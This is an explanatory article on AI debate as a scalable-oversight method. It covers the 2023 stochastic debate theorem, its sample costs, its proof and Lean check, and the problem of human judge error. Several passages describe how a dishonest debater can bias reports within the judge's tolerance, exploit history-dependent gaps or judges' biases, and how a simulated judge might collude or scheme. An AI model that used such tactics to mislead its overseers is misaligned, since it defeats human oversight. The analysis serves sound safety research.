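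The proof needs to know how often an average misses by much more than the typical amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a version of the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for averages of independent answers:

P(|average − p| ≥ s) < 2 · exp(−s²N/3)

The right-hand side depends on s and N only through s²N, so halving s requires quadrupling N to keep the same guarantee. Setting s to 1/(8d) turns the exponent into −N/(192d²), where 192 is 3 times 8². With N = 192d² ln 100, the right-hand side equals 2/100, so the judge's average is off by 1/(8d) or more in fewer than one test in fifty.

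### How much of the 19.9 million is avoidable

Nearly all of it is. The constants in the proof are generous, and a theorem about growth rates doesn't require tuning them.

The choice of inequality accounts for a factor of 6. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard result, has 2 · exp(−2s²N) on the right-hand side and gives the same guarantee with about 3.3 million answers instead of 19.9 million. If people split evenly on a question and the judge collected all 19.9 million answers, the chance that its estimate would be off by at least 1/(8d) would be about one in ten trillion, while the proof only requires a chance below one in fifty.

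The tolerance accounts for much more. Theorem 6.2, the 2023 result for stochastic oracles, has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, so an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Irving remarked in a discussion of the computer-checked proof that the 3/5 success probability matters only because it exceeds 1/2. When the right answer is yes, M accepts with probability above 2/3, so errors could lower that figure by almost 17 percentage points before A became more likely to lose than to win. Under the protocol's thresholds, the misreports that an honest B lets pass change M's acceptance probability by less than half a percentage point, whatever K is.

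Suppose instead that the judge allowed a difference of 1/(20K), that B aborted at 1/(10K), and that both debaters could predict human answers exactly. By the same reasoning as in the theorem, completeness would be about 0.65 and soundness about 0.45, the same gap as between 3/5 and 2/5. With Hoeffding's inequality and K = 1, the judge would need about 920 answers, roughly 21,600 times fewer than before. Letting the judge's average be off by 1/20 instead of 1/1,200 reduces the number of answers by a factor of 3,600, and using Hoeffding's inequality reduces it by another factor of 6.

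This leaner design comes from a rough calculation, not from the 2023 paper, and real debaters would not predict perfectly. It still needs roughly 920K² answers, and that number can't fall much further for questions on which people are closely divided, because any test needs on the order of 1/δ² answers to tell apart two probabilities near 1/2 that differ by δ.

Questions whose answers split unevenly need fewer answers. For the contract with 100 checks, about 3,100 answers are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 11 in 1,000 from one of 4 in 1,000, with a 1% risk of error either way. Near an even split, the same gap of 0.7 percentage points would take about 110,000. The protocol uses the same sample size for every question, so it doesn't collect fewer answers when the split is uneven.

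The judge could also stop early when the answers are clear. In the dispute over study 14, about 200 answers would separate A's 75% from B's 60%. But early stopping would give a dishonest A a reason to keep its misreports small, since small ones would still take a full sample to detect.

The size of the rater pool can also limit how many answers a dispute needs. If only 5,000 people are qualified to assess a trial and each person's opinion is stable, the judge can get the exact share by asking all of them, so no dispute needs more than 5,000 answers, however small the tolerance. This doesn't hold if the same person might answer differently on another day.

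The formal version of the protocol has its own constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust them over the paper's. Figures such as 19.9 million are therefore specific to the protocol as written in the paper. The growth with K² is much harder to avoid, because the tolerance has to shrink in proportion to 1/K and the sample size grows with the inverse square of the tolerance.

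### Which costs grow with the length of the task

Theorem 6.2 gives three costs, where O(·) leaves out constant factors such as 192 and 150², and l is the length of an oracle question:

- Each honest debater runs in time O(K²T log T).
- The judge runs in time O(K² + l log T).
- The judge asks people O(K²) questions.

The human judge's workload does not depend on the length T, because the judge tests only one report, with a precision that depends only on K. The workload can still grow with T in procedures where K grows with T, such as a chain of checks.

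The debaters, by contrast, have to be accurate in every round. If each had a 2% chance of a bad estimate in each of 1,000 rounds, at least one bad estimate would be almost certain. The protocol therefore lowers the chance of a bad estimate in one round to 1/(50T), which keeps the total chance over T rounds below 1/50. Because the Chernoff bound falls exponentially as N grows, this takes only 192 d² ln T more samples per step, which is the source of the log T in the number of samples required.

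With K = 1 and T = 1,000, each debater draws about 50 million samples per step. For a task of a million steps, which is a thousand times longer, that rises by only 60%, to about 80 million. The total over the whole debate also depends on the number of steps. If every step of the 1,000-step task involved human judgement, each debater would draw about 50 billion samples.

These predictions take no human time, but each one takes computation. The honest debater does tens of millions of times as much work as a single run of M, even though that work grows only slightly faster than T. Purely mechanical steps need no sampling. A language model that could state the right probability directly would not need to sample either, but it would have to be accurate to within 1/(8d), which is less than a tenth of a percentage point when K = 1.

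The other logarithm, in the judge's time, comes from looking up earlier bits of the transcript. A disputed step can depend on up to l of these bits, and writing down the position of each takes about log T binary digits, or about 20 when T is a million. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* counts only oracle queries as time, so its checked result does not cover the time these lookups take.

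### When a debate saves human work

If people answer every question M asks, they give at most T answers, and the result is right more than two thirds of the time, slightly better than the theorem guarantees for a debate. The debate therefore saves human work only if a constant times K² is well below T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write the condition as K = o(√T), meaning K divided by √T shrinks toward zero as tasks get longer. The saving grows without limit if K stays fixed, but longer tasks never make the debate worthwhile if K grows in proportion to √T.

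Even this comparison makes the debate look better than it should, because T also counts mechanical steps. In the caffeine review, twenty studies mean about twenty questions about flaws, even if the literature search and statistics take thousands of steps. The fair comparison is between K² and the number of questions people must answer when M runs.

The table compares these numbers for some of the machines whose K appeared earlier. The last column uses the design that needs fewer answers, about 920K².

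| Machine | K | Questions M asks people | Answers per dispute, written protocol | Answers per dispute, leaner design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | 1 | 1 | 19.9 million | 920 |
| Majority of 10,001, each "yes" with probability 2/3 | 6 | 10,001 | 716 million | 33,000 |
| Majority of 1,001, each "yes" with probability 1/2 | 25 | 1,001 | 12.4 billion | 580,000 |
| 100 checks, all must pass | 61 | 100 | 74 billion | 3.4 million |

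In all four cases, having people answer every question would take fewer answers than even the leaner design. For the contract, the written protocol needs about nine times as many answers as there are people in the world, while lawyers checking it directly would read 100 clauses. The comparison improves with size only for the two-thirds majority, because its K stays near 6. With a million voters, the leaner design would need 33,000 answers instead of a million. The written protocol would save work only above 716 million voters.

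The theorem shows that the amount of human work can stay constant as tasks grow, but only very long and very stable tasks benefit. A research project with a few hundred judgement calls is too short unless someone finds a test that requires much less human work.

A debate in which B never aborts needs no human answers, so the average number of answers per debate could be far below the number needed for a dispute. But once the remaining steps are mechanical and lead to "yes", B will lose if it lets the debate continue. It then has nothing to lose by aborting at the last human judgement, where an unlucky sample could let it win. A developer who wants disputes to be rare would have to penalise B more for a failed abort than for an ordinary loss.

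Raising a 60% guarantee to 99% by majority vote takes about 130 debates, while raising a 2/3 guarantee to 99% takes about 43 runs of M with human answers. If B aborts in every debate, the task has to be about three times as long before debating takes less work than running M with human answers.

### Counting bits instead of answers

In a newer result, the judge needs to read a few dozen bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the debaters' messages, to reach the right verdict. In its model, the debaters have unlimited computing power and every step has a fixed answer.

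Their method applies the fixed-answer protocol of 2023 to a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each take two bits and output one. B points to a gate whose output A has written down wrongly. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, with log₂ s identifying the gate and three giving its output and two inputs. When a debate would end with the judge doing a long calculation, the debaters can treat that calculation as the circuit and dispute a single gate of it. The result therefore covers every problem in PSPACE, and the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

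No method could do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the input. A judge who reads q bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2^q different positions, so the judge has to read about 20 bits to be able to reach any of a million input bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say the judge reads about 20 bits for an input of that size, regardless of how hard the problem is. That figure is somewhat optimistic by their own formula, which gives 43 bits for a circuit with a trillion gates.

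The gap between 43 bits and 19.9 million answers arises after B has pointed to a step. If the step is a logic gate, reading three bits is enough to check it. A step that depends on a human judgement with a 75% chance of "yes" is just as easy to find, but checking it takes a sample of answers whose size grows with K². The 2026 bound therefore corresponds to the log T in the judge's reading time, and nothing in it corresponds to the number of human answers needed. The paper lists the effect of adding questions about human values as an open problem.

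Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a judge who chooses at random which bits to read. For a function that depends on all n input bits, such a judge must still read at least log₂ n − 3 of them to be right two thirds of the time, so randomness saves at most a few bits. The debaters in this variant are still deterministic, and each bit has the same value every time it is read. The paper adds that it is unclear how to define other randomised debates that would still be convincing and useful. The 2023 stochastic protocol is one candidate, but most of the work it requires is getting repeated human answers, which debate query complexity does not count.

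Both ways of counting measure the resources needed to reach a correct verdict. Holland and colleagues found in September 2026 that accurate reports and a correct verdict do not limit what else a transcript conveys.

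## Why the honest side wins: the proof and its formal check

Suppose 75% of raters would call study 14 flawed and A reports 75.1%. The debaters then draw the bit using 75.1% as the probability of "flawed", just as M would if 75.1% of raters called the study flawed. If B never aborts, this happens in every round, so the whole debate is a run of M with a slightly altered oracle, whose probabilities are A's reports.

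Brown-Cohen and colleagues base their proof of Theorem 6.2 on this comparison. If every report is within 1/d of the truth, the altered oracle is within 1/d of the real one, so by the Lipschitz condition M's acceptance probability changes by less than K/d. Since d is at least 150K, the change is less than 1/150.

The rest of the proof deals with sampling error. The honest debater and the judge both estimate probabilities from samples, and either sample can be unrepresentative by chance. The table shows how much the proof allows for each source of error.

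| A's chance of winning | Right answer is yes, A is honest | Right answer is no, B is honest |
|---|---|---|
| M with the true oracle | above 2/3 | below 1/3 |
| Reports that are slightly off | minus 1/150 | plus 1/150 |
| Disputes that go the wrong way | times 49/50 | plus 1/25 |
| Bad estimates by the honest debater | times 49/50 | plus 1/50 |
| Result | above 3/5 | at most 2/5 |

### When the right answer is yes

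An estimate is good if it is within 1/(8d) of the truth. With the protocol's sample sizes, an honest A's T estimates are all good with probability at least (1 − 1/(50T))^T, which is never less than 49/50.

A dishonest B can abort even though A's report is good. B then wins only if the judge's sample is unlucky, which happens with probability less than 1/50. B has T opportunities to abort but can use only one, so A's total probability of losing this way should be at most 1/50, even in a long debate.

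B can also decide when to abort after seeing the bits, so the proof has to cover every possible rule for that decision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this by backward induction, working from the last round to the first. They compare the debate with a machine M′ that is identical to M, except that when M would output 1, M′ outputs 0 with probability 1/50. From any point in the run, M′ therefore accepts with probability at most 49/50, which in effect accounts for one abort in advance.

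The induction shows that the following holds after every round t, as long as A's estimates have all been good and B has not aborted. Some oracle O_t, within 1/d of the true oracle, satisfies

P(A wins) ≥ P(M′ outputs 1 with oracle O_t, continuing from the same bits) · (1 − 1/(50T))^(T − t)

This is easy to check after the last round. If the last bit is 1, A's probability of winning is 1, while M′ accepts with probability only 49/50. If the last bit is 0, both probabilities are 0.

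Now suppose the inequality holds after round t, and step back to just before that round. A's estimate in round t is good with probability above 1 − 1/(50T), which supplies one more factor of that size. Given a good estimate p̂, the next bit is 1 with probability p̂. Whichever bit comes up, B has two options:

- If B continues, A's chance of winning is at least the right-hand side of the inequality, by assumption.
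- If B aborts, A wins with probability above 49/50, which is more than M′ can ever offer.

So B cannot push A's chance of winning below the probability that M′ accepts. Averaging over the two bits, with weights p̂ and 1 − p̂, gives the probability that M′ accepts if the oracle answers this question "yes" with probability p̂. O_{t−1} is O_t with only that answer's probability changed to p̂, and the proof then moves to the previous round.

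At the start of the debate, the bound becomes

P(A wins) ≥ (2/3 − 1/150) · (49/50)² ≈ 0.634

which exceeds 3/5. One factor of 49/50 comes from M′ and the other from A's estimates.

### When the right answer is no

Now B is honest and A can report whatever it likes. No sampling test has a sharp edge, so the proof divides A's error in a round into three ranges:

- **Below 3/(8d).** B should let the report pass. It aborts by mistake with probability below 1/(50T), and the proof counts every such mistake as a loss for B. Over T rounds this adds at most 1/50.
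- **From 3/(8d) up to 3/(4d).** B may or may not abort. If it does, A survives the judge's test with probability below 1/50. If it doesn't, the false report becomes part of the altered oracle, which is still within 1/d of the true one.
- **3/(4d) or more.** B overlooks the error with probability below 1/(50T). If B aborts, A survives the test with probability below 1/50. A's total chance of winning is therefore below 1/25.

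A can choose a different range in each round, depending on how the debate has gone. The proof again uses an adjusted machine, this time one that favours A. When M would output 0, this M′ outputs 1 with probability 1/25. From any point it accepts with probability at least 1/25, so A never gains by telling a large lie instead of continuing. The same backward induction then gives

P(A wins) ≤ 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5

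Small misreports carry almost no risk for A, so a debater trained only to win has a reason to bias every report by about as much as the judge tolerates. In the 2024 version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect successful training to produce a model that can argue honestly for the correct answer. The theorem guarantees that there is an efficient honest strategy with a good chance of winning, but a slightly biased A can win a little more often than an honest one.

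### Repeating the debate

The majority verdict of several debates is more reliable than a single verdict, because the honest debater has at least a 60% chance of winning each debate, whatever happened in the earlier ones. If the chance is exactly 60%, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 debates, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101.

If the honest debater has a 60% chance of winning each of N independent debates, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the majority verdict is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/50). If the chance is 1/2 + g, with g > 0, the bound is e^(−2g²N). Reaching the same bound therefore takes a hundred times as many debates at 51% as at 60%.

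Repeating the debate removes only errors due to chance. If a dishonest A could win a single debate with probability above one half, more debates would make the wrong verdict more likely.

### Reports that depend on the history

The induction changes the oracle's answer to one question at a time. This step has a gap, because the paper defines an oracle as having one probability of "yes" for each question, but A's report in a given round can depend on anything earlier in the debate.

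If the same question comes up in rounds 5 and 9, A can report a different probability for it each time. The proof works backwards through the rounds, so it first sets the oracle's probability for that question to A's figure from round 9, then overwrites it with the figure from round 5. The altered oracle then no longer matches A's figure for round 9.

A related problem arises even if no question recurs. The induction supplies one oracle for the history in which round t produced a 1 and another for the history in which it produced a 0. The proof uses the same oracle for both, but A may plan to answer the next question differently in the two cases.

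An example that is not in the 2023 paper shows that the gap matters. Suppose M tests whether opinion is rising by putting one question to two million raters. It outputs "yes" if the second million answers contain at least 400 more "yes" answers than the first million. If each rater answers "yes" with probability 1/2, M outputs "yes" by chance about 29% of the time, so the right output is "no".

Changing the question's probability affects both halves equally, so the difference between them barely changes. K = 1 is high enough for this machine under Definition 6.1, and the judge then tolerates errors of up to about 0.17 percentage points.

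If A reports 49.88% in each of the first million rounds and 50.12% in each of the second million, the second half will contain about 2,400 more "yes" answers than the first, and M will output "yes" about 99.8% of the time. B can't prevent this, because every report is off by only 0.12 percentage points and A would almost certainly pass the judge's test. According to the theorem, A should win at most 40% of the time.

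The guarantee for an honest A still holds. A draws fresh samples in every round, so its errors average to zero. Averaged over those errors, each bit is 1 with exactly the true probability, and a debate without aborts is a run of M with the true oracle. B can gain only from a bad estimate or an unlucky sample after an abort, and each adds at most 1/50 to B's probability of winning. A therefore wins with probability at least 2/3 − 1/25, or about 0.627. This argument assumes, as the theorem does, that A's predictions of human answers have no systematic bias.

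The gap is also harmless for the chains and majority votes discussed earlier. An extra "yes" never hurts A there, so A can do no better than raise every report as far as it is willing to risk. A single altered oracle describes that strategy, so the values of K given for those machines still hold. The theorem of Holland and colleagues about a biased A also concerns a shift that is the same in every round, which a single altered oracle can describe wherever M makes a query.

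Their test for average error over a window of rounds would catch A in the polling example, since a bias of 0.12 points becomes detectable over a few dozen rounds. It would not reliably catch an A whose errors change direction. Suppose M asks questions in pairs, where each question has an even chance of a "yes", and counts how often the two answers agree. If A raises its reported probability of a second "yes" by 0.001 when the first answer is "yes" and lowers it by 0.001 when the first answer is "no", the chance of agreement rises by 0.001, but the errors tend to cancel in the average. A constant error of the same size, raising both probabilities in every pair by 0.001, would increase the chance of agreement by only 0.000002.

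There are two ways to repair the theorem. One is to define K more strictly, so that it limits the effect of every oracle whose answers can vary with the history. The induction then works, because each history has its own probability and nothing is overwritten. But this makes K larger. In the polling example, K rises from below 1 to about 1,100, close to the square root of the number of questions, so a debate would no longer save any human work.

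The other repair keeps the original definition and changes the protocol. In each round, a fresh copy of A would give the report after seeing only the bits that M reads at that step. The copy's report could not depend on whether it was in the first million rounds or the second, so a single altered oracle would describe its reports. The rules for cross-examination already allow such copies, and the change adds one query to the model per round.

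### Small lies about mechanical steps

The proof also needs a repair for mechanical steps. It treats every report as the altered oracle's answer to a query, but M makes no query at a mechanical step, so the Lipschitz condition doesn't limit the damage from a false report there.

Suppose a machine never queries the oracle. It writes a 0, copies it 1,000 times and outputs the last copy. With K = 1, A can report a probability of 0.0015 instead of 0 at each copying step, which is within the judge's tolerance of 1/600. In about 78% of debates, one of the draws turns the 0 into a 1. A then reports accurately, so the machine copies the 1 to the end and A wins.

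The fix is for B to abort at a mechanical step if the report is not exactly right, and for the judge to allow no difference there. The judge can be this strict because it carries out the step itself, without sampling error.

### What the computer checked

Theorem 6.2 also has a version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Irving announced the Lean version in November 2023 and described the theorem as fairly simple. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the main purpose of formalizing it was to learn Lean.

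In the code, the debaters are Alice and Bob, and the judge is Vera. In each round, Alice receives all the bits so far and returns a probability. Bob sees the same bits and Alice's probability, and either accepts or rejects it.

The Lean proof relies mainly on two definitions. The first describes a probability distribution with finitely many possible results, so the proof does not need some technical conditions about integrals. The second describes a randomised computation that can query an oracle but has no access to its definition, which lets Lean count the queries. Each participant's oracle has its own label, so Lean can count Vera's queries separately from Alice's and Bob's.

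Under the formal theorem, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, whether it argues for or against the claim. The theorem covers correctness but not memory use, according to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*.

The clearest difference from the written protocol is that the formal version uses a built-in random draw instead of the debaters' two numbers. Its definition of probability allows only finitely many outcomes, so it can represent a single biased bit but not a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. Lean therefore checks only the part of the argument that assumes a fair draw. The proof that adding the debaters' two numbers produces a fair draw is short, but it exists only on paper.

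The advice to trust the formal constants over the paper's is sound, because the printed proof contains mistakes. For example, when it bounds the judge's error, it divides by 48d² where its own version of the Chernoff bound gives 192d². This mistake is harmless, because the correct figure still yields the required 1/50.

The Lean check is stronger evidence on the problem of history. Alice receives every earlier bit, so her report can depend on the whole history. A theorem that holds against every such Alice therefore covers the strategy from the polling example. The theorem can be true only if its Lipschitz condition also limits oracles whose answers vary with the history. The code allows this, because a question can be a bit string of any length and so can contain all the earlier bits.

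The project's description mentions only one change to the Lipschitz condition, the fixed input, so a reader could easily combine the K from the paper's definition with the guarantee from Lean. For the polling machine, that reader would use a K below 1, but the guarantee requires a K of about 1,100.

Irving called the 2023 result a baby step and hoped to formalize later results on the same foundation. Irving (2025), in *Outcome indistinguishability*, announced an addition to the code for later AI safety theory. The addition proves that a fairly small circuit can imitate a true distribution of outcomes so well that no test from a chosen class can tell the two apart by more than a set margin.

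## Human errors that repeated sampling does not remove

Even with the repairs, the theorem guarantees only that the verdict matches what M would output given people's answers. If most people get a question wrong, the debate reproduces their mistake.

Suppose study 17 in the caffeine review counted every student assigned to take caffeine, including those who soon stopped. Statisticians recommend this approach, called intention-to-treat analysis, because students who stop may differ from those who continue. Suppose also that 70% of raters mistake this for a flaw and the rest call the study sound. An honest A then has to report 0.7. If A reported 0, which is the right answer about the study itself, B could abort and win.

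A larger sample only makes the judge more certain of the 0.7. If a fraction p of raters give the wrong answer, the average of N answers has an expected squared error of

p² + p(1 − p)/N

More answers shrink the term that contains N, which comes from random disagreement, but they do not change p², the systematic error. With 100 answers, the average is typically within 4.6 percentage points of 70%, and with 10,000 it is typically within half a point.

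Majority voting increases the error rate on questions that each rater is more likely than not to get wrong. If eleven raters err independently, each with probability 0.7, the majority is wrong 92% of the time. Voting helps when raters are usually right, and with an individual error probability of 0.3 the majority is wrong only 8% of the time.

Intention-to-treat analysis also tends to give smaller estimates, because some of the students it counts as taking caffeine took very little. A review that drops 70% of the studies that use it will be biased toward concluding that caffeine works. B can't dispute any of A's reports, because they are all accurate.

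B also cannot explain the method to the raters, who see only the bits that M reads at that step. A designer could write M so that each question comes with arguments from both sides, but this may help least where people are most confident. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges with lower confidence benefited more from debate. The paper also describes the risk of judge hacking, in which AI systems learn to exploit judges' prior beliefs and biases.

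### Raters who are wrong together

The model treats every answer as an independent draw. Raters picked at random from a large population still answer independently when a misconception is widespread in that population. Independence fails when the raters in one sample share an influence that another sample would not have, such as a training session or a badly worded set of instructions.

If any two answers in a sample have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

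p(1 − p) · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If p is the probability that the human answers yes and ρ is the correlation between any two answers, the variance of the average of N answers never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however large N is. With p = 0.75 and a correlation of just 0.01, the average is typically off by at least 4.3 percentage points, so the average of 19.9 million answers is no more accurate than the average of 100 independent ones. The judge's test at K = 1 allows a difference of only 0.17 percentage points. For the average to be as reliable as the proof requires, ρ would have to be below about one millionth.

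The model also assumes a new rater for each of M's queries. Suppose 1.1% of lawyers reject every clause they read and the others accept every clause. If a different lawyer reads each of the 100 clauses in a contract, the contract passes 33% of the time. If one lawyer reads all 100, it passes 98.9% of the time. Each clause has the same chance of passing either way, so testing single clauses can't distinguish the two procedures. The theorem applies only to the one with a new lawyer for each clause.

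Nobody will collect 19.9 million human answers for one dispute, so developers have a strong reason to use a reward model, an AI model trained on a limited number of human judgements to predict others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this is the usual practice, and that the judge's oracle is therefore likely to be flawed. A reward model can easily supply millions of draws, but they all share its errors. If it gives a probability of 0.72 where people would give 0.75, the judge will measure 0.72 very precisely, and an A that predicts people correctly will lose the dispute.

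B may not notice such an error if both debaters come from the same base model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's.

### Probabilities that move

Each question must also have a fixed probability of "yes". With real raters, this probability depends on who is in the pool and what state they are in. In a comment on a post by Irving, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and that manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction.

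Even small shifts in raters' judgments matter. If A learned from last year's raters that 75% would call study 14 flawed, but only 74.5% of this year's raters would, an honest A will almost certainly lose the dispute. A reward model avoids this drift if it is frozen, but not if a developer keeps retraining it on new answers.

The human's answer also depends on how a question is worded. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' account of the caffeine review, A lists everything relevant to each decision, including text from the study. Using a different excerpt from the same study makes a different question, with its own probability. If the plan lets A choose the excerpt, A can pick the one that favours its side and still report the probability accurately.

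### Predicting people to a tenth of a point

The proof relies on honest debaters whose estimates fall within 1/(8d) of the truth, which they reach by querying the oracle millions of times.

A real debater can only query its own predictions, and averaging those gives it a more precise estimate of what it already believes about people. If A's belief is off by two points and B's is accurate, B can abort and win even when A is arguing for the right answer. If both make the same error, B accepts A's reported probability and the debate continues with the wrong value.

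Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether the debaters could work with an approximately correct oracle O′ instead. Their thresholds already allow a small error, since a debater that knew O′ exactly could be wrong by almost 1/(8d) without harm.

Looser thresholds would allow larger errors, but only up to a limit that shrinks as K grows. If an honest A's predictions can be off by η, the judge has to let reports with errors that large pass. A dishonest A can then shift every report by η, which can change M's acceptance probability by almost K times η. When the right answer is no, M accepts with probability below 1/3, so this change must stay below 1/6 to guarantee that A's chance of winning is under one half. Prediction errors must therefore stay below 1/(6K). This limit is about 17 percentage points when K is 1, which seems achievable, but only 0.7 points when K is 25, as in an evenly split vote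 among 1,001 people.

### When people are wrong about some questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ask whether debate could work if the oracle answers some questions incorrectly. They suggest studying errors on an arbitrary set of questions of limited size, or on a random set.

The Lipschitz condition, which limits the effect of changing every probability slightly, helps little in either case. If people are wrong about a single question by 0.7, the condition allows M's acceptance probability to change by almost 0.7K. Even when K is 1, that is far more than the 1/6 a debate can tolerate.

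When A can influence which questions come up, it is less realistic to assume that human errors are randomly placed, though such errors would be easier to handle. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of questions, and A looks for a plan whose conclusion depends on one of these mistakes. If A considers 200 plans that each depend on a different randomly chosen question, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one such plan. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* likewise argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

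### Is the full computation safe?

Charlie Steiner raised the problem of biased judges in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). In that protocol, A splits a claim into subclaims and B assigns probabilities to them. Steiner imagined people who rate every claim as probable if its tone is positive and improbable if its tone is negative. A could choose subclaims to which these people assign inconsistent probabilities. B would then lose either for disagreeing with them or for being inconsistent.

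Irving replied that, for debate to be safe, the full computation, with every branch of the argument carried out, has to be safe even if slightly perturbed, and training has to produce one of those perturbed versions. Biased judges can make the full computation unsafe, and a debate that reproduces it faithfully will then be unsafe too. Irving called this a big issue. Automated safety research is one worrying case, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

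Steiner's trap doesn't arise in the 2023 protocol, because B never states any probabilities. But the 2023 theorem covers only whether the debate reproduces M, and a human judge's bias toward cheerful wording would still directly affect M's output.

### Letting B reject answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to move some of this burden from the computation to the protocol. To stay safe when people are systematically wrong, M would have to avoid their errors by using different questions, which is a lot to require. Irving instead assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though no one knows which ones, and adds a rule to the debate.

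Under this rule, B chooses a set of questions to reject. Whenever one of them appears in the computation, B can replace the human answer with any other answer. The set may cover at most a fraction ε of questions, weighted by how often each comes up.

In the caffeine review, B could reject the questions about intention-to-treat studies and mark those studies as sound, which would remove the bias toward "yes". But B can also overrule people who are right. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win only with an argument that survives any errors on a fraction ε of questions. The rule protects against a wrong "yes" but not a wrong "no", since B has no reason to correct a mistake in its own favour.

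If the fraction is measured over all the questions people normally receive, B may be able to reject every question that matters in a particular debate. Suppose people receive a million different questions about studies, all equally often, and ε is 1%. B can then reject 10,000 questions, which could include all twenty in the caffeine review, so A could never win. Wei Dai made a similar objection in a comment about the problem of whether a given computer program ever halts. The questions relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so B can reject every one of them.

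Measuring the fraction over the questions that come up in debates would make this harder for B. If ε is 10% and only the review's twenty questions count, B could reject two. But the assumption about people then becomes much harder to defend. Irving warns that trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions that people rarely face and usually get wrong. People could be right 99% of the time in ordinary life and still be wrong about most of what the debaters ask them.

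B's choice of questions is also far too large to write out. Irving suggests saving a copy of B, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking it about each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff every time keeps its choices consistent, and the judge can test it on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which rejections will matter, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

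Dai also asked how to set ε when many questions have no known right answer to compare people's answers with. Irving suggested that in some cases a team of experts with more time can give more accurate answers, which gives some idea of how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second method isn't amazing. Its weakness is that it finds the largest ε at which the system is still useful, which may be well below people's real error rate.

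### The assumption of good human input

A safety case is a developer's argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The sketch assumes "good human input", meaning that the judges' answers reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions they are actually asked. These answers can come from people or from a model that simulates them.

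According to the version of the sketch that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, posted online, random errors should cancel out during training. The sketch therefore requires limits on two systematic errors: how far people's judgements differ from reality, and how far the simulated judge's judgements differ from people's.

Trial debates could provide evidence about people's errors. In mathematics, researchers could compare judgements with known answers, although the results might not carry over to other fields. Elsewhere, they could check for known biases but might miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable. The main worry about the simulated judge is that it might deliberately misrepresent people, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Tests might rule this out by showing that the judge model isn't capable of such scheming.

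The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements, but it still describes human input as likely to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

Dai worried that debaters would push judges toward questions unlike any they had considered, which people might answer in confusion or only after long philosophical reflection. Irving broadly agreed, and hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when the questions become too unfamiliar. If they reported uncertainty too often, the method would not be competitive.

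Steiner asked why anyone needs debate if human input is already good. The reply was that a debater can point out flaws that judges can recognise but couldn't find themselves, and that judges have to rule on only one small subclaim. This reply works well for errors that come from overload, such as missing one bad clause in a long contract. It works less well for the misconception about study 17, which raters hold even when that study is all they have to judge.

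### Computations that survive wrong answers

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if it reaches the right result even when people get a few answers wrong. In July 2026 they showed how a person can verify such computations without an opponent. They argue that because human judgement is error-prone, an output that changes when a few answers change is not very meaningful anyway.

Here ε is the fraction of answers that can be wrong without changing the output. If a wrong answer changes which questions are asked later, the definition counts only the wrong answers, not the changed questions.

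Their simplest protocol for such computations has four steps:

1. The AI system runs the whole computation and records every question and answer.
2. It sends the judge a short code, called a hash, that fixes this record so that the system can't change it later.
3. It proves, with a standard cryptographic method, that the computation outputs "yes" if the recorded answers are correct.
4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, asks a person each question, and accepts only if every answer matches.

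If ε is 1%, the judge checks 200 answers, and a record with more than 1% false answers escapes detection at most 13% of the time. If the record has fewer false answers, robustness ensures they don't affect the output. The cryptography assumes a dishonest system has limited computing power, but other versions of the protocol work without this assumption.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-system method of this kind works for every computation that uses an oracle. Debate avoids this limit when answers are fixed, because B points to the false answer and the judge needs only one human answer.

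Robustness allows a few answers to be wrong by any amount, while the Lipschitz condition allows every probability to be slightly off. If each answer in an ε-robust computation with fixed answers now goes wrong with probability at most e, then on average at most a fraction e of the answers are wrong. By Markov's inequality, the chance that more than a fraction ε are wrong is at most e/ε. The output can change only in that case, so the Lipschitz constant K is at most about 1/ε. The argument still works if the errors depend on what happened earlier in the run.

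A machine can have a small K even if a single mistake can change its output. For example, a machine that asks 1,000 questions but outputs the answer to just one of them has a K of about 1. The 2023 theorem covers this machine but gives no protection if people share a misconception about the question whose answer it outputs.

A robust review can tolerate some human errors, but they count toward the same limit as false answers from the AI system. If a review can tolerate 3% wrong answers and people are wrong about 1% of its questions, the system can answer only another 2% falsely without affecting the result. The judge then needs 100 checks instead of 67.

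The result also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose an honest AI system records the majority view on every question, but each rater has a 1% chance of disagreeing with that view. The system would pass all 200 checks only 13% of the time, the same as a system that had falsified 1% of its answers. Taking a majority vote on each question would remove most of this noise.

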